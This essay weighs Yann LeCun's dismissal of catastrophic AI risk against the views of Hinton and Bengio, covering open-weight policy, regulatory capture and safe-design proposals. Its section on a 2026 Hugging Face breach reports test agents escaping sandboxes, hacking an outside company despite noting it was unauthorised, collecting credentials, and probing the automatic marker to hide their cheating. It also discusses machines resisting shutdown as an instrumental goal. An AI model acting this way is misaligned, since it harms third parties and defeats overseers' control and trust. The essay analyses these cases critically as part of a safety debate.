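In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which had come close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict such models. Microsoft and Meta signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Only days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as sharing a position. Then OpenAI and Google signed too, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American developer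 to refuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

Signing a letter commits a company to little, and Nvidia, which organised this one, had its own interests because it sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model. Still, two of the three companies LeCun accused in 2023 had by then publicly opposed both a safety bill and restrictions on open weights.

Amodei (2026) answered on 27 July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good, and pointed out that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals. He asked for three other things:

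- The United States should stop selling powerful chips to China and crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release, while weaker ones from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

Techdirt, a site that covers technology policy, replied that these demands would cripple open models even without a ban. This criticism has considerable merit. The strongest open models come from Chinese companies, and the first two measures are meant to slow those companies down. Amodei himself says that a shortage of chips would hamper the training of models beyond the reach of American law. The tests would apply to all developers but would burden open ones more, because only they would have to show that a model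 stays safe after strangers have removed its safeguards. No one yet knows how to do that reliably for a very capable model.

Amodei can answer that the burden is heavier because the risk is greater. He also says that tests should determine how risky open models are, and cites research on training methods that might make them safer. Open models could pass the tests if such methods work. Otherwise, his rule would in practice keep the most capable models closed, though he has never called for such a policy.

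Some evidence does favour LeCun. By mid-2026 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were all calling for regulation again. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that their companies already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle with it. It also reports that Hassabis wants open-source representatives on the board of his proposed watchdog, which might help a little.

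### Applying the charge to Meta

"Regulatory capture" can describe what a company wants, what influence it has, or the rules that result, and LeCun tends to treat evidence of the first as proof of all three. Kevin Wei and colleagues distinguished these more carefully in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, presented at the 2024 conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about which outcomes would count as capture, which companies had influence, and how those companies used it. Fifteen of the experts pointed to agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems politicians discuss.

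Anthropic has a commercial motive, and its talk of catastrophe helps set the agenda. It also had influence in California, but used it to make the bill milder. The bill failed, and companies were still publishing strong open models in November 2026. LeCun can show that Anthropic has an interest and some influence, but not that it has secured a law that serves that interest.

Meta also had a motive in 2024, because a bill holding developers responsible for misuse would have made it riskier to give models away. Meta lobbied against the bill while its chief AI scientist argued against it in public, and the governor vetoed it. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly about this kind of result, where industry pressure leaves a country with weak rules or none. By that standard, Meta came closer to regulatory capture than Anthropic did.

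The veto of SB 1047 suited Meta, but it wasn't regulatory capture if the law would have done more harm than good. Many people with nothing to gain from the veto opposed the bill, and Hinton and Bengio supported it without having a closed model to sell. Whether the veto was bad for Californians depends on how dangerous the models were likely to become.

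## Can the risk of catastrophe be set aside, as LeCun says against Hinton and Bengio?

In March 2024 LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the concentration of power through closed AI was "a much bigger danger than everything else" (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He can be right only if AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If a model could help someone kill millions of people, or could escape its operators' control, outside scrutiny and a wide choice of assistants would not be enough to justify an irreversible release.

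### How far apart the three prizewinners are

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. The signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. LeCun, who did not sign, wrote on Twitter that it was premature to discuss how to make superhuman AI safe when nobody had a basic design for an AI as clever as a dog.

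Three weeks later he faced Bengio in Toronto at a Munk Debate, where the audience votes before and after. Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research "poses an existential threat", against LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. Support for the motion fell from 67 to 64 per cent, according to figures posted under Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) counts this as a win for LeCun's side. But a shift of three points means very little, because the voting system broke down and people voted later by email.

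LeCun and Mitchell didn't agree either. By von Wendt's account, which openly sides with Bengio, Mitchell expected AI to stay below human level for a long time, while LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible but thought people would keep it under control. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, and told CBS News that it was less likely than an asteroid strike or a global nuclear war. Asteroid strikes and nuclear war are an odd pairing, because few people who study nuclear war think its chances are tiny.

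Hinton's estimate is far higher. *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, by 董, reports that the BBC asked him on 10 September 2026 whether there was more than a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within ten years, and he said that 10 per cent was not unreasonable. He added that the risk is very hard to estimate because humans have never made anything cleverer than themselves. In a July 2024 essay, Bengio cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of harm on the scale of extinction.

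Nobody can check any of these numbers, but Bengio's point does not require them all to be equally good. He argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that when the stakes are this high, people need very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. LeCun therefore has more to prove than Bengio. LeCun's case rests on his reasons for expecting people to stay in control.

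### No wish to dominate

LeCun's oldest reason for setting the risk aside is that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that humans compete for status because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine has no such history. LeCun often points to orang-utans, which are clever but mostly solitary and show little interest in dominating others.

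This is a good answer to the scenario in the Terminator films, but Hinton and Bengio have a different worry, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell explained to LeCun in an online exchange in 2019. In his example, a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. It has no instinct to survive, but it can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so a clever enough robot would have a reason to stop them. Researchers call staying switched on an instrumental goal, one that a system pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. Access, money and power can also become instrumental goals.

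LeCun replied that nobody sensible would build such a robot without adding safeguards to its goal. So he denies that competent people would build a badly designed machine, but he doesn't really dispute that one could be dangerous. Bengio adds in his essay that some people might deliberately give an AI the goal of preserving itself.

### Machines that can only pursue set objectives

LeCun calls his own proposal for a safe design objective-driven AI. He described most of its parts in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A system of this kind would choose its actions in four steps:

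1. It estimates the current state of the world, *s*₀, from its cameras and other sensors.
2. Its world model predicts what each possible action *a* would lead to: *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).
3. It scores the predicted states. A task cost *C* is high if the job remains undone, and guardrail costs *G* are high if, say, a robot arm would swing a knife near a person.
4. It searches for the series of actions with the lowest total, *C* + *G*, carries out the first of them, and starts again.

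An objective-driven machine would check every plan against its guardrails, no matter how the user worded the request. A language model has no such step. Its developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests, but an unusual request may get past that training.

*G* is hard to write. Designers have to describe harm well enough for a machine to recognise it in advance, and the world model has to predict it correctly. Bengio explains in his essay that if the description is only approximate, the machine can still do easy tasks while respecting every reading of the rules. When a task is hard, it searches for plans that obey the letter of the rules but miss their purpose, as a company's lawyers might search a tax code for loopholes. LeCun expects engineers to close such gaps one at a time, but Bengio doubts they would get many tries against a machine smarter than they are.

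In 2023 LeCun acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated objective-driven AI. Part of it has since been made to work. In June 2025 Meta's FAIR released V-JEPA 2, a world model that let a robot arm pick up and place unfamiliar objects in rooms it had never seen, with success rates of 65 to 80 per cent. The arm planned by looking for actions that would bring its predicted view closer to a picture of the goal. This covers steps 1 to 4 but leaves out the guardrails. AMI's H-JEPA, from October 2026, also plans actions for robots. But a robot moving a cup correctly is weak evidence that a very capable machine will stay within its guardrails when they conflict with its goal. LeCun has said that world models may take about a decade to mature, according to Fortune (2025).

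The models that companies release now are language models, which LeCun doesn't defend as a safe design. The notes to a podcast he recorded after leaving Meta, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, list his argument that they are "intrinsically unsafe". He was more reassuring in Seoul on 12 October 2026, where he said that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers, according to 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. But users of an open-weight model can remove that fine-tuning.

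Objective-driven AI wouldn't solve this problem either. If a company published such a system in full, anyone with a copy could delete *G* and keep the rest. LeCun's design might stop a machine from going wrong by accident, but it wouldn't stop an owner who wants it to do harm.

Hinton and Bengio are also looking for safer designs, and their views here are closer to LeCun's than the insults suggest. In August 2025 Hinton proposed giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. LeCun answered that this was a simplified version of his own idea, which is to hardwire objectives and guardrails into AI, including submission to humans and empathy. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 he was markedly more optimistic that a technical fix existed. But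 he said that people at the leading companies suffer from "motivated cognition", meaning that they avoid thoughts that threaten their good opinion of themselves. In November he told CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers". He still disagrees with LeCun, largely about whether companies will wait for a safe design before they build something dangerous.

### Gradual progress and jet aircraft

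LeCun thinks developers will have time to make AI safe. 박 reports that LeCun told an audience in Seoul that AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so a superhuman machine can't suddenly appear and take over. LeCun also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

Gradual progress helps because people can learn from small accidents before they face large ones, but how much it helps depends on how quickly they respond. Bengio notes that laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place, and that before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, himself included, expected abilities like ChatGPT's to be decades away.

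The comparison with jets weakens the case for open release. Aviation became safe because engineers investigated crashes and regulators could act on the findings. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet within days of the second crash. If investigators found an equally serious fault in an open-weight model, nobody could take the copies already downloaded out of use.

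### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of a test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, the website where developers share most open-weight models. OpenAI had given them a very difficult exam in finding and exploiting software flaws. They were supposed to work separately in sandboxes, which are computers meant to be isolated from everything else. But they found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages, and hundreds of them joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the breach for about a week.

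LeCun said in his interview with Forlini that October that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. He called them "totally preventable" and blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

He is largely right that OpenAI could have prevented it. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not applied the protections it uses for customers. When it later tested the model with those protections, attempts to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. 董 reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, also blamed weak containment rather than any drive towards autonomy. But OpenAI had tested this sandbox, and the agents got out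 by combining flaws nobody knew about.

LeCun is wrong that the agents did exactly what OpenAI asked. OpenAI describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, and carried on. Others refused to take part, so the task can't have required the attack. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents already had a way to produce the exam's answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic marker worked, so they could hide their cheating from it.

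The agents were trying to pass an exam, not to rule anyone, which fits LeCun's first argument. But Russell's coffee robot isn't trying to rule anyone either, and he uses it to show how a harmless goal can lead to dangerous behavior. According to OpenAI, some of the agents stopped working on their own exam questions and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded earlier cheating and so may have encouraged more. In a post that September, Bengio warned that companies may be rewarding AI that cheats without getting caught.

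LeCun's explanation also undermines his earlier reason not to worry. In June 2023 he was confident that people were "not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes, as Fortune (2023) reported. In 2026 he said that the sandboxes leaked and that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity, which is a good reason to worry. It is not enough to say that a better developer would have coped if safety depends on competent developers and OpenAI, one of the richest, failed for weeks to act on warnings from its own staff. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models, too, hacked real systems during testing.

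None of this was close to a catastrophe. It happened at a company that keeps its best models closed, so closed development doesn't guarantee control. But OpenAI could restrict access to the weights of the model responsible and halt the model's work. The company expects other models, "including open-source ones", to reach similar abilities soon. Thousands of people would then run them, each with their own sandbox or without one.

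### How limited are the models?

LeCun can still argue that the models are too limited to do much worse. He told the audience in Seoul that today's AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and lacks a proper understanding of the physical world. He said that outside mathematics and software development, it only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated.

It is a large exception. In November 2026, researchers using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI also released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central problem in the theory of computing since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Nobody could have found these proofs by repeating what was already known.

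The exception also covers the abilities that matter most for this argument. Hacking is a software skill, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed no understanding of the physical world. AI research is also mostly mathematics and software. Bengio pointed out in 2024 that AI wouldn't have to match people at everything to become dangerous. If it matched the best AI researchers, a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once and use them to build stronger AI.

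Recent evidence suggests that AI hasn't reached that point. Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own research and reported the results on 17 November 2026 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of the marks and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered. These failings look very much like the weakness LeCun describes. A computer can often check whether a proof is right, but nobody has a similar test for whether a research question is worth asking.

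A week earlier the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had brought its predicted dates much closer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Epoch's results are a reason to doubt these forecasts. But Epoch measured what models could do in one month, which can't show how long the gap will last.

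According to the podcast notes, LeCun predicts that the industry will recognise by early 2027 that it needs something other than language models. The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs* reports that Hinton told a conference in August 2026 that he expects AI to be smarter than people at everything within "the next few to 20 years", and "probably less". LeCun may be right that language models will never become that capable. That would make a takeover by them less likely, but it would do little to reduce the danger that someone uses one to attack a power grid or design a virus.

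### Hinton and Bengio on open release

Hinton's objection to open release is mainly about people of that sort. In the autumn of 2023, LeCun asked on X whether open source could have stopped Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the Terminator films. Hinton answered, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," and added that the good guys would always have bigger ones. LeCun replied that "AI is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities", and said he could not see the relevance, according to Benzinga's *Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too*. His reply describes what AI's designers intend and doesn't address Hinton's concern about what other people could do with it.

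Hinton made the comparison again in Toronto on 9 February 2024. He said that publishing big models was like letting people "buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", a chain of electronics shops, because bad actors can then fine-tune the models. He urged regulators to stop such releases (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024, *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*).

The comparison is unfair to open models in one way, since they have beneficial uses that a bomb lacks, such as helping a hospital with its records. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, made a more useful comparison while sharing a stage with Hinton in August 2026. She said that physicists publish most of their work openly while governments strictly control uranium, Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*. She meant that "open versus closed" is too crude a choice. Training is the expensive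 step in AI that few can manage, much as enriching uranium is the hard step in making a bomb. A company that publishes a model's weights has already done that step for others, while readers of a published paper would still have to do it themselves. So a government could leave open science alone and still restrict the weights of a few dangerous models.

Bengio's essay makes the objection more carefully. He grants that, at the time of writing, open release may help safety more than it harms it, because it lets academics study models that aren't yet powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. He worries about what happens as models improve. He asks whether it would be wise to publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, and invites anyone who finds the answer obvious to think again about publishing human-level AI.

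He also disputes the idea that good AIs will beat bad ones because there are more good people. An owner's good intentions don't guarantee that the AI will behave well, and having more defenders doesn't help much if attackers have the advantage. Someone could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once, and the disease would spread while everyone else was still looking for a cure. Fear of catching it might stop a human attacker but wouldn't stop an AI. LeCun's supporters can fairly answer that making a virus takes a laboratory and practical skill as well as instructions, though this obstacle gets smaller as models become better at guiding people through the work.

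Bengio shares LeCun's fear of a few companies holding immense power, but he doubts that publishing weights will prevent it, because so few organisations can afford to train the strongest models. He would rather put outsiders on those companies' boards, require the companies to disclose what their models can do, and let trusted researchers examine the models without taking copies. This would preserve some of the scrutiny LeCun wants, but it would do much less for a country that wants an assistant no foreign company can switch off.

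Bengio thinks elected governments rather than chief executives should decide when a model has become too dangerous to publish. LeCun told CBS News that his disagreement with Hinton is ultimately about faith in people, and that he trusts the world's institutions to keep AI safe. But institutions need some power over developers to do that, and LeCun opposed SB 1047, which would have given California a little of that power.
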